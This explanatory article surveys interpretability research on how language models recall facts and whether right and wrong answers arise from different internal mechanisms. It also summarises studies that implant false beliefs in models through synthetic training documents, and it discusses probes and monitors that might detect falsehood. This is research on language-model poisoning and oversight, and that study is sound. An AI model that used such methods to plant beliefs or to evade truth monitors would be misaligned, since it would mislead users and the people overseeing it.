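# Do language models recall correct and incorrect facts by different internal mechanisms, and how can the difference be tested?

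## How a language model recalls a fact, and how its layers can be read

In research on language models, factual recall means producing a fact that the model learned in training and that the prompt does not supply. A model that continues "The capital of the USA is" with "Washington" has recalled a fact. A model that continues with "New York" has produced roughly the right type of answer, a large American city, but the statement is false. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which computations inside a trained model produce its behaviour, have a fairly detailed account of correct recall but a much less detailed one of errors. A monitor of the model's internal states might catch false answers before anyone reads them if they come from a separate process, but it would probably have less information for telling them apart if true and false answers come from the same process.

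*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same prompt to distinguish three kinds of output. The model may give the correct answer, "Washington D.C.", a wrong answer of the kind the prompt calls for, such as "New York", or a phrase that doesn't answer the prompt, such as "the best city in the world". Only the first two are recall. Refusals and hedges belong with the third. An experiment that counts both wrong answers and non-answers as errors may well find internal differences between correct outputs and errors, but some of them will be differences between answering and not answering.

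The length of a wrong answer isn't known in advance, and the model may keep writing after it without a break ("New York and it is awesome"). Gupta and colleagues therefore had a second language model, Gemini 2.5, judge whether each wrong continuation stated a fact and where that fact ended.

### From a prompt to a ranked list of tokens

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Models divide text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Each run of the model produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the model again.

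Most studies of recall look only at the first token of the answer. The gold token is the first token of the correct answer, here "Washington". The emitted token is the first one the model produces, such as "New" if it answers "New York". If the model is about to write "the city of Washington", the emitted token is "the", and a researcher who compares only the two tokens will mark the answer wrong.

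Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each of its several heads computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then brings over a weighted mix of their information. The MLP works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the view of the MLP as a key-value memory, in which one set of weights responds to patterns in the incoming vector and a second set holds the vectors that the MLP adds when those patterns occur.

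Both parts add their output to a running vector, so the state at one position after layer l is

x(l) = x(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where a(l) is the output of attention and m(l) the output of the MLP. This running vector is the residual stream. Since layers only ever add to it, a later layer can undo an earlier contribution only by adding something that cancels it.

Information flows only forward through the text, so the state at "USA" can draw on "The capital of the", but the state at "capital" cannot draw on "USA". The model predicts the next token from the last position, "is", which can draw on the whole prompt. It rescales (normalises) the final vector at that position and multiplies it by the output (or unembedding) matrix, W_U. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and sorting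 these gives each token a rank, with rank 1 being the most probable.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. For example, if "Washington" had a logit of 16 and "New" had a logit of 14, softmax would make "Washington" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "New". Lowering the logit for "Washington" by 2.5 would then make "New" more probable than "Washington", even though the logit for "New" stayed the same.

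Ferrando and colleagues point out that the logit of "Washington" is a sum, because the final vector is a sum and the output matrix is linear. It has one term for each attention head, one for each MLP and one for the original token vector. Researchers can therefore estimate how much a single head contributed to "Washington" and how much to "New", although the rescaling complicates this a little.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

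The model applies its output matrix only after the last layer, but nothing prevents a researcher from applying it sooner. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist did so with GPT-2 and named the method the logit lens:

LogitLens(x(l)) = W_U · Norm(x(l))

Norm is the model's final normalisation. The formula gives the prediction the model would make if all later layers contributed zero. Applying it at every layer and recording the rank of one chosen token gives that token's rank trajectory. "Washington" might rank 20,000th after the first layer, 800th halfway up, 6th a few layers later and 1st at the end (these numbers are also invented). A researcher can plot the trajectory of "New" for the same prompt beside it, or summarise either trajectory by the first layer at which the token enters, say, the top 10.

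The logit lens can mislead because intermediate layers need not represent a token in the form that the output matrix expects. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in two model families, BLOOM and OPT, the lens often ranked the input token as most likely in more than half of the layers. For the example prompt, it would then show "is" instead of a city. They also measured how far the lens systematically favours some tokens over others, compared with the final output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the gap was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large model from one family.

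Their remedy, the tuned lens, puts a learned correction in front of the same formula:

TunedLens(x(l)) = LogitLens(A(l) · x(l) + b(l))

Each layer has its own matrix A(l) and vector b(l). Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts A(l) and b(l) to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final distribution over tokens and the lens's distribution, averaged over a large body of text. This divergence is the sum over all tokens of p · log(p/q), where p is the model's final probability for a token and q is the lens's probability. It is zero when the two distributions match.

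Gupta and colleagues compared the two lenses and found that they give quite different results in early layers. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, the largest share of top-ranked tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to the logit lens failing to decode early states, which is consistent with what Belrose and colleagues found.

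The tuned lens could also produce common words by itself, because its correction includes a constant. Gupta and colleagues tested this by retraining the lens with the weight of "the" in the training loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still ranked near the top in early layers. This is decent evidence that the states do contain the frequent words. Either way, a logit-lens rank of 20,000 for "Washington" at layer 2 gives almost no information about whether the model has the fact.

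The tuned lens has a more serious limit for studying errors. It is trained to match the model's own final output, which may be false. On a prompt where the model ends up at "New York", a better lens shows "New" at an earlier layer. Belrose and colleagues chose this target because a probe trained on true answers can pick up information that the model itself has not learned. But the training then partly aims at a smooth climb of the emitted token, whether the answer is true or false. A trace of "Washington" that later layers reliably cancel would hurt the lens's score, so training will tend to filter it out. The distortion may be mild, because the lens learns one fixed correction per layer and can't tailor it to the answer to a particular prompt. Researchers still have to rule it out before drawing strong conclusions from the shape of a wrong answer's trajectory.

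### Activation patching

Activation patching can test whether later layers use the information a lens reveals. Neither lens can show this, because neither changes anything in the model. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt, such as "The capital of France is", and saves the state at one layer and position. The experimenter then runs the model on "The capital of the USA is" and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. If the output changes from "Washington" to "Paris", the copied state was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. An example from Lincroft and colleagues shows why lens readings need this kind of check. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens at layer 20 ranked "France" first and "Paris" third at the word "Tower". Copying that same state into a prompt about the city of the Colosseum changed the output from "Rome" to "Paris".

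### Three steps to a correct answer

Most later work on recall builds on the account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, by Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). They studied GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, and kept only prompts the model completed correctly. On their account, MLPs in the early layers first load information about the subject onto the last token of its name, a step the researchers call enrichment. Information about the relation, such as "capital of", then passes to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention heads in later layers extract the attribute that fits the relation from the subject's state and write it to the last position, where it becomes the answer.

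Geva and colleagues found evidence of enrichment using the logit lens. They took the 50 top-ranked tokens at the end of the subject's name and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia passages about that subject, leaving out common words. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Deleting the output of early MLPs, ten layers at a time, cut this share by about 88% in GPT-2, while deleting the output of attention cut it by less than 30%.

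To trace how information moves, they used attention knockout, which stops the last position from attending to chosen earlier positions over a run of neighbouring layers. Blocking access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking access to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked at earlier layers, so information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject.

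To test for extraction, one can pass each attention layer's output at the last position through the output matrix by itself. If attention writes the answer there, the answer should be the top token for at least one layer. In GPT-2 this happened for 68.2% of the prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before extraction, the answer's average rank in the subject's own state was about 1,000. This suggests that the state at "USA" encodes "Washington" among very many other things, and that later heads do most of the selecting. For about a third of the prompts, no attention layer had the answer as its top token, so this account explains most of the correct answers but not all of them.

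The USA example also differs from many of the prompts behind these results because its relation comes before its subject. In "The capital of the USA is", the state at "USA" may therefore already favour information about capitals. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first, so its state cannot depend on the relation. Geva and colleagues still found the same order of events at the last position for both arrangements.

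### An answer as a sum of partial contributions

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured what individual components add to the logits, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They found that the answer emerges from several contributions added together, rather than from a single item being looked up and passed along, as the three steps suggest. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of related tokens, largely regardless of the question. For Germany, related tokens include "German", "Rhine" and "BMW" as well as "Berlin". Other heads attend to the relation and raise many of its possible answers, such as "London", "Rome" and "Canberra", whichever country the prompt names. Mixed heads do some of both, and the MLPs at the last position mostly raise possible answers to the relation without favouring the right one. "Berlin" ends up with the highest logit because it is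 both related to Germany and a possible answer to the relation, so both kinds of contribution raise it.

Chughtai and colleagues explain the idea with a toy problem, deciding whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold, so adding the circuits' outputs solves a problem that neither circuit can solve alone. For example, 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 each score −0.5.

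A sum of this kind can easily give the wrong answer. Heads that respond to the subject sometimes boost irrelevant facts. Chughtai and colleagues found that "basketball" was boosted on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country. "New York" is strongly associated with the USA and is also a city, so it could plausibly gain support for both reasons and overtake "Washington" even if every component worked as usual. This is a conjecture that their experiments do not test. Their dataset was also small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it ranked in the top ten, though it usually ranked first.

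An experiment on capital cities shows two answers competing in this way. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts that began with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. In Pythia-1.4b they found a single attention head that pushed towards the memorised answer, "Warsaw". Multiplying that head's contribution by −0.7, which reverses and shrinks it, raised the share of answers taken from the prompt, such as "London", to 88% and cut the share of memorised answers to 4%. However, the prompt supplied the wrong answer in this experiment, unlike when a model produces "New York" unaided.

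### How the account has held up since 2025

These findings come from GPT-2, GPT-J and the smaller Pythia models, which are old and weak by the standards of 2026, so they may not all carry over to newer models. But *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still describes the same outline as the canonical picture, in which the model builds up information at the subject, passes on the relation and retrieves the object. It treats additive recall as a refinement of this picture.

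The order of events has the most direct confirmation. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) tested four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters by patching, which here means copying the internal state at the last position of one prompt into the last position of another. Patching from a prompt about the language of France into "The capital of France is" should yield "French" if the copied state encodes the relation. Patching from a prompt about the capital of Japan should yield "Tokyo" if the state encodes the country. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, patches began to transfer the relation reliably at layer 10 and the country only at layer 20. In early layers, patches at the country's own token succeeded 90 to 100% of the time while patches at the last position almost never transferred the country, so the model had already encoded the country but had not yet moved it to where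 it could affect the output.

The location of enrichment seems less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) examined 17 models and confirmed that early MLPs are important in the GPT and Llama families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, early attention seemed to matter more. However, in one of their tests, replacing the output of those attention layers with a corrupted version barely reduced the effect. They judged that test too weak, and a stronger one that blocked the output altogether supported the original finding. The result for Qwen is perhaps not yet firm, but it is a reason not to assume that every model loads facts in the same place.

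Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, go further and call the common belief that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading. They froze the subject's state at successive layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to find the layer after which the model no longer needed to update it. That layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8 in Qwen, early enough to fit the three-step account. But reaching that point usually took several layers, some of which the model could skip. In about 80% of cases, a different set of layers, mostly deeper ones, could do the same job when they forced the computation through them. It is unknown whether the model uses these alternative layers this way in a normal run.

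Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) found a similar additive pattern in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, which studied facts that change over time, such as the club Cristiano Ronaldo played for in 2010 and in 2020. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the year affected the answer by two routes, one through the subject's state and one directly to the last position, and the two contributions added together. They describe this kind of recall as selection among competing answers, which seems a better starting point for understanding errors than the retrieval of a single stored item.

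Newer studies by Choe, Hochman, Niwa and their colleagues also restricted their main analyses to questions that the model answered correctly, as Geva and colleagues did in 2023. When a model wrongly answers "New York", the same steps may have run but their contributions added up to the wrong answer, or one of the steps may have failed. Experiments on correct answers alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

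## What it would mean for the mechanisms to differ

If a model answers "Washington" on one run and "New York" on another, its internal states usually differed somewhere, because the final vector determines the probability of every token. (The exception is random sampling, which can produce either answer from the same probabilities.) Finding some internal difference between right and wrong answers is therefore easy and shows little. The claim that right and wrong answers come from different mechanisms is stronger and can mean several things.

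### Three senses of "different mechanism"

In the most literal sense, mechanisms differ when different components produce the answer. Every head and MLP in a standard transformer runs on every prompt, so a component counts as "used" only if the answer depends on it. Yu and colleagues' experiment on capitals is a fairly clear example. One head pushed towards the memorised capital, and a separate head four layers later promoted the capital named in the prompt. False answers would differ from true ones in this sense if they depended on a head that true answers did not need.

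Second, the same components might carry out a different procedure. For instance, an attention head might draw mainly on "USA" in one run and on "capital" in another. The important heads would then be the same for right and wrong answers, so to find the difference, a researcher would have to trace what information each head moved.

In the third and weakest sense, the same procedure runs on different stored content. Someone who copies a phone number from a misprinted directory does the same thing they would do with a correct one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often appear together in training text. A model that relies on this link will answer "Chicago" correctly when asked where Obama taught law and incorrectly when asked where he was born, which was Honolulu. (The paper's own example of a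 correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, which he did not.) The internal vectors for "Chicago" and "Honolulu" still differ, but a detector could tell which answer is false only if it had information about Obama's birthplace from another source.

### Four ways to arrive at "New York"

The model may have stored a wrong association that it recalls by the same mechanism as a true one, in which case only the content would differ.

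Alternatively, recall may start normally and fail at one stage. Early layers may retrieve too little information about the USA, information about the relation "capital of" may not reach the last position, or later attention heads may extract the wrong attribute, such as the largest city.

The model may also guess from the type of answer and how common each candidate is, with little use of the subject. It must still use the subject to some extent to reach "New York", since a guess that ignored the USA could just as well be "London".

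Finally, the model may retrieve "Washington" and still output "New York" because other contributions give "New" a higher logit. The selection margin, which is the gold token's final logit minus that of its strongest competitor, would then be negative, though perhaps only slightly. This kind of competition seems to depend on training frequency, as the models Yu and colleagues tested kept to the memorised capital more often for countries common in the training data.

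The table lists each hypothesis's predictions, which are inferences from the three-step account of correct recall. No single experiment has tested them all.

| Hypothesis | Gold token's rank trajectory | Emitted token's rank trajectory | Blocking attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong association | Stays low, or rises only as far as other answers of the same type | Rises at the layers where correct answers usually rise | The emitted token loses much of its probability |
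| Failed stage | Stops rising at the stage that failed, though the gold token may rank fairly high in the subject's own state | Rises late or weakly, or normally if the model extracted the wrong attribute | Small effect if information about the subject never arrived, large if the model extracted the wrong attribute |
| Guess | Rises along with other common answers of the type | Rises in much the same way for many subjects | Small effect |
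| Lost competition | Rises clearly above other answers of the type before a competitor overtakes it | Overtakes the gold token, probably in later layers | The gold token loses much of its probability, while the emitted token may lose or gain |

The gold token's trajectory needs a baseline. "Washington" is a common word and will probably rise on any prompt that calls for an American city. If it reaches fifth place, a researcher should check how "Chicago" and "Boston" rank before concluding that the model retrieved the capital.

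Blocking the subject is the better test for telling a wrong association from a guess. Cheang and colleagues used it on 12,293 questions built from Wikidata, a database of facts, and measured how far the output probabilities of LLaMA-3-8B shifted. They counted a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if the shift exceeded the average for correct answers. Of the wrong answers, 1,406 exceeded this threshold and 7,381 (84%) fell below it. The threshold is quite high, since some correct answers must also fall below it, so the 84% probably includes errors that depend moderately on the subject.

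This test cannot distinguish a wrong association from a lost competition if the subject also supports the wrong answer that wins. If a model gives "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, the error could be either, depending on whether "Honolulu" rose first in the model's predictions. More than one hypothesis can also apply to the same error. For example, if early layers load almost nothing about an obscure person, that failed stage would leave the model mostly guessing.

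### The learned falsehood

The wrong-association hypothesis gives the simplest argument against a universal internal sign of falsehood. Suppose a model's training text consistently gave New York as the capital of the USA. Training rewards the model for predicting the text, whether or not the text is true, so the model would store "New York" the same way it stores any other capital. It would then recall "New York" by the usual steps, which need not mark the answer as false.

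Researchers have found directions in models' internal states that separate true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of how such a signal could arise without any built-in notion of truth. False statements tend to cluster. In a corpus of news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that encodes whether a statement is false can therefore better predict the text that follows.

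They built a one-layer transformer that reads a subject x and then an attribute y. If g(x) is the attribute that the model has learned for x, the trained model adds this vector to the residual stream, up to a constant factor:

ζ(x, y) = −α₁e(x) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) + β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y)

Here e(x) is the input vector for subject x, u(y) is the output vector for attribute y, g⁻¹(y) is the subject that the model has learned for y, and all four coefficients are positive. If y is the attribute the model has learned for x, the two subject terms partly cancel, and so do the two attribute terms. The squared length of ζ is then smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ than for any other attribute. Normalisation turns this difference in length into a difference that a linear classifier can detect.

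The formula compares y only with the model's memory. Ravfogel and colleagues define the true attribute here as the one that is frequent in training. If training had paired the USA with New York, "New York" rather than "Washington" would produce the cancellation. Such a signal might detect a lost competition, where the output disagrees with what the model has stored, but it would miss a wrong stored association. Their model is very small, and larger models may also compute other signals.

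Training could still favour the truth indirectly, for example because true statements fit together better. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that only reproduced the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the share was 59.0% in a model with 86 million parameters. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the share was 43.5 to 48.8% across four model sizes, and Krestnikov traces the shortfall from 50% to the wrong solutions being slightly shorter. With a different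 false rule, which corrupted only one step of each solution, the share was 55.6%, so a model can favour correct solutions even when the errors are consistent. These models learned to calculate rather than recall facts, but the training objective is the same.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on facts. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated one false fact as true. They then read the middle layers with the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how an intermediate state affects the final one, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect" among the ten top-ranked tokens. Just after the original model had read a false statement, the count averaged 0.534, compared with 0.007 for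 a true one. The trained copies averaged 0.006 on the false fact they had learned and 0.324 on false facts that only other copies had learned. Training therefore removed nearly all of this signal for the learned fact but only part of it for the others. The test measured how the models read a statement, not how they recalled one, and it would miss any sign of falsehood that does not take the form of such words.

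Some learned falsehoods are easier to distinguish from true facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of training on Llama models and applied probes, simple classifiers that read internal states. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them, but missed all the invented events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before. Slocum and colleagues note that these probes may have learned to detect quirks of the synthetic documents, so a successful probe does not prove that the model represents the claim as false.

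A model can also learn to give a false answer while retaining the true one. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave wrong answers when responding in its own words, but still assigned more probability to the right ones in multiple-choice questions. Training text that described a world in which a false fact was true displaced the original fact more fully than text that instructed the model to assert the false one.

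Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, show the same kind of split with capitals. They trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each target. In direct comparisons between the true and false capitals, the models preferred the false one in 95.8 to 100% of cases. Each model then played a game in which it answered seven yes-or-no questions about whether a country's capital was in a group of four cities, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7 to 21.3% of games. It corrects for a single inconsistent answer, so it hides weak effects of the training. Even so, the models seem to have kept much of their information about the true capitals, and "Berlin" may be outcompeting "Paris" more than replacing it.

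The learned falsehood shows that a general truth signal is not guaranteed, because a model can store at least some false claims in a form that the usual readouts classify as true. It does not show that most errors are like this. "New York" is a poor candidate for a learned falsehood, since nearly all text about the American capital names Washington. A widely repeated misconception would be a better one. Judging by the counts from Cheang and colleagues, wrong answers that depend strongly on the subject also seem to be a minority, at least on their questions.

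### Right answers without recall

A correct answer does not prove that the model recalled a fact. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored that fact or because the name sounds Swedish. They collected separate sets of prompts for recall, shortcuts and guesses, and ran their main tests on GPT-2 XL.

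The recall examples were correct answers about well-known subjects that the model ranked in its top three under at least five wordings of the question, excluding any that a known shortcut could explain. The shortcut examples used invented subjects, about whom the model cannot have stored anything. The model answered that "Hirashima Hideyoshi" was a citizen of Japan, presumably because of the name, and that "Balo Windhair" was a citizen of Canada, an answer that the wording of the prompt tends to produce for anyone. The guesses were answers that appeared under only one wording of a question about an obscure subject.

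Blocking attention to the subject cut the answer's probability by about 80% for recall and 40% for guesses, but had no such effect for shortcuts. Recall depended on middle-layer MLPs at the end of the subject's name, while guesses depended more on late MLPs at the last position. Given only measurements of this kind, a small classifier could sort prompts into recall, guesses, shortcuts, and ordinary text with no fact to complete with 72 to 78% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance.

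The 40% figure means a guess can depend quite heavily on the subject, so blocking shows only a difference of degree. The result for shortcuts is also a little odd, because a model has to read a name to infer a nationality from it. The set includes both name-based shortcuts and shortcuts based on the wording, which don't need the subject, so the average may hide a difference between the two kinds.

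These sets don't provide a comparison between correct and wrong guesses, because Saynova and colleagues checked correctness only for the recall set, and a question about an invented person has no right answer. They also examined 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, taken from CounterFact, a dataset used in many studies of recall. A shortcut could explain 510 of the answers, and about 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised. Roughly 700 answers fall into at least one of these groups. The number produced without recall may be lower, since the filters show only that a shortcut was available, but studies that treat every correct answer as recall have probably averaged over several processes.

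Whether an answer is correct and whether the model recalled it are therefore separate questions, which gives four cells:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled | "Washington" as the capital of the USA, from a stored fact | "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace, from a stored link between the two |
| Guessed | "Paris" as the capital of France, because it is the best-known French city | "New York" as the capital of the USA, because it is the best-known American city |

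The cells describe where the emitted token came from. If the correct token competes with another and loses, the case belongs in one of the two incorrect cells, depending on whether the winning token was a recalled association or a guess.

Both guesses in the table follow the same rule, which gives the right answer for France and the wrong one for the USA. A perfect detector of guessing would flag both, yet it could look like a good detector of falsehood. Suppose that the model recalled 90% of its correct answers and guessed 80% of its wrong ones (invented figures). The detector would then flag 80% of the errors and only 10% of the correct answers, even though it detects only guessing. To test whether falsehood itself makes a difference inside the model, an experiment has to compare correct and incorrect answers that were both recalled or both guessed.

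## Rank trajectories of right and wrong answers to ordinary questions

The simplest way to look for a difference is to ask a model many factual questions, sort its answers into right and wrong, and compare how the answers rise in rank through the layers. Gupta and colleagues did this in four models (GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B). Most of their work on recall concerns correct answers, and the comparison with wrong ones is in a short appendix. They claim little for this comparison, but any study with the same design will have the same problems.

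### How deep correct answers appear

Gupta and colleagues used facts from MQuAKE, a dataset with prompts such as "The Statue of Liberty is located in", whose answers were one to three tokens long. For each token that the model got right, they read every layer with the tuned lens and recorded the first layer at which the token's rank reached a given threshold. They averaged this layer over prompts.

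In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, single-token answers emerged at about layer 15 on average, while the first token of a longer answer emerged at about layer 25. In Llama 3 8B, the averages were about layers 20 and 25. Later tokens in an answer emerged at earlier layers than the first token. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first, second and third tokens emerged at roughly layers 27, 20 and 12 on average. Gupta and colleagues infer that the first token takes the most computation because it sets the direction of the answer, and the model may also have to anticipate the tokens that follow.

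A simpler explanation for the later tokens is that once the text contains "New", a model can guess "York" without knowing anything about the question. The averages also cover very different numbers of prompts. For two-token answers in GPT-2 XL, 285 prompts contributed a first token and 2,190 contributed a second. It's hard to see how the model could get so many second tokens right after so few correct first tokens, unless the experimenters supplied the first token. If they did, the second-token average includes many facts that the model would have got wrong unaided. The imbalance is smaller in Llama 3 8B, where 1,086 prompts contributed a first token and 2,378 contributed a second.

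### What a crossing layer measures

A token's rank can worsen as well as improve from one layer to the next, so a token may enter the top 10, drop out and return. Gupta and colleagues use the first crossing in their main plots and repeat the analysis with the last crossing, after which the token stays within the threshold.

An invented model with eight layers shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose it answers one question correctly with "Washington" and a different question wrongly with "New York". The emitted tokens have these ranks:

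| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Washington" (right) | 900 | 700 | 500 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 3 | 1 |
| "New" (wrong) | 6,000 | 2,000 | 9 | 40 | 15 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

"Washington" enters the top 10 at layer 7 and stays there, so its first and last crossings are both 7. "New" enters at layer 3, drops out, returns at layer 6, drops out again and settles only at layer 8. Which answer looks quicker depends on the summary:

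| Summary | "Washington" (right) | "New" (wrong) | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First crossing, top 10 | 7 | 3 | Wrong answer |
| Last crossing, top 10 | 7 | 8 | Right answer |
| First crossing, top 5 | 7 | 8 | Right answer |
| Mean rank over layers | 277 | 1,011 | Right answer |
| Median rank over layers | 45 | 13.5 | Wrong answer |

The mean depends almost entirely on the first two layers, where "New" ranks in the thousands, while the size of those ranks doesn't affect the median. The mean and median differ in the same way when researchers combine ranks across prompts at a single layer. If a token ranks 5th on nine prompts and 40,000th on a tenth, its mean rank is about 4,000 and its median rank is 5.

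Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, use another measure, the layer at which the mean rank of the model's eventual choice improves most. In the example, this would give layer 4 for "Washington" and layer 2 for "New", where both tokens are still far outside the top 10. They avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions and ranking only the four options against each other. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the steepest improvement came at layer 18 of 32 on three of four datasets. On one of these, MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 45% at that layer and 59% at the end, so a fair number of answers changed in later layers.

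### The comparison with wrong answers

For wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues kept only the continuations that the Gemini 2.5 judge had classified as stating a fact. As with correct answers, they then tracked the ranks of the tokens the model had emitted rather than those of the gold tokens.

In all four models, the last token of a two- or three-token answer still appeared at an earlier layer than the first. But multi-token answers no longer needed more layers on average than single-token ones. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that the recall mechanism takes less effort to produce the first token when the model is recalling something other than the true fact. They say only that the measure could be used to study how the mechanisms of correct and incorrect recall differ.

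An early crossing shows only the layer at which a token became readable. It doesn't measure "effort", since every layer runs whatever the answer. In Pythia, the ten-layer gap between single-token and longer answers would disappear for wrong answers if the first token of the longer ones crossed at layer 15, or if the single-token ones crossed at layer 25. Only the first case would fit the hypothesis, and Gupta and colleagues describe the comparison without stating the layers in their text.

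They also report no significance test and don't give the number of wrong answers. This matters little for the correct answers. If crossing layers in Pythia had a standard deviation of 8 layers (an invented figure), the average for the first token of its 353 two-token answers would have a standard error of about 0.4, which is small compared with a gap of ten layers. An average over ten wrong answers would have a standard error of about 2.5. Without the counts, a reader can't tell how precise the averages for wrong answers are. The claim that right and wrong answers differ would also need its own test, because it compares one gap with another.

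The main problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the right and wrong answers belong to different questions. The questions concern different subjects and probably a different mix of relations, and the answers consist of different tokens. In the running example, the correct answer is "Washington D.C.", which Gupta and colleagues count as five tokens. That is too long for their plots of one- to three-token answers, while "New York" would fit. Using known-fact errors, where the same model gets the same fact right under another wording, would at least hold the fact constant.

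### Frequent tokens have a head start

Wrong answers might instead appear early because they are frequent tokens, which dominate the tuned lens's predictions at early layers. When Pythia-6.9B or Llama 3 8B predicted a determiner such as "the" as the next word in ordinary text, that word first reached rank 1 at around layer 5 on average. Predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives first reached rank 1 at around layer 20.

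An answer that begins with a common token will therefore tend to cross early. Suppose a model names The Hague as the capital of the Netherlands. Its first token, "The", would probably rank near the top from the first few layers, so its first crossing would look like very quick recall even if the model had not yet used any information about the Netherlands. "Amsterdam" has no such advantage, though "New" probably has some because it begins many phrases.

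In Pythia, about 80% of the first-layer predictions that came from the ten most frequent tokens had changed by the final layer. Using the last crossing would therefore discount the early appearance of a common token that drops out and later returns, but it would not help with a common token that stays near the top throughout.

Frequency could explain the result only if wrong answers began with more frequent tokens than right ones. Some evidence suggests that wrong answers are more popular. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page on it. When ChatGPT answered wrongly, it named something more popular than the true answer in roughly 40 to 70% of cases, depending on the dataset.

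The pattern was strongest for birthplaces. The median wrong city had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true birthplaces of the same players. ChatGPT also repeated the same cities so often that there were only 13% as many distinct wrong answers as errors. An average crossing layer over such errors would mostly describe a handful of tokens. For films, by contrast, the median wrong director had pages in 5 languages and the median right one in 21. Frequency might therefore make wrong answers look early for some relations and late for others, and the average would depend on the mix of relations.

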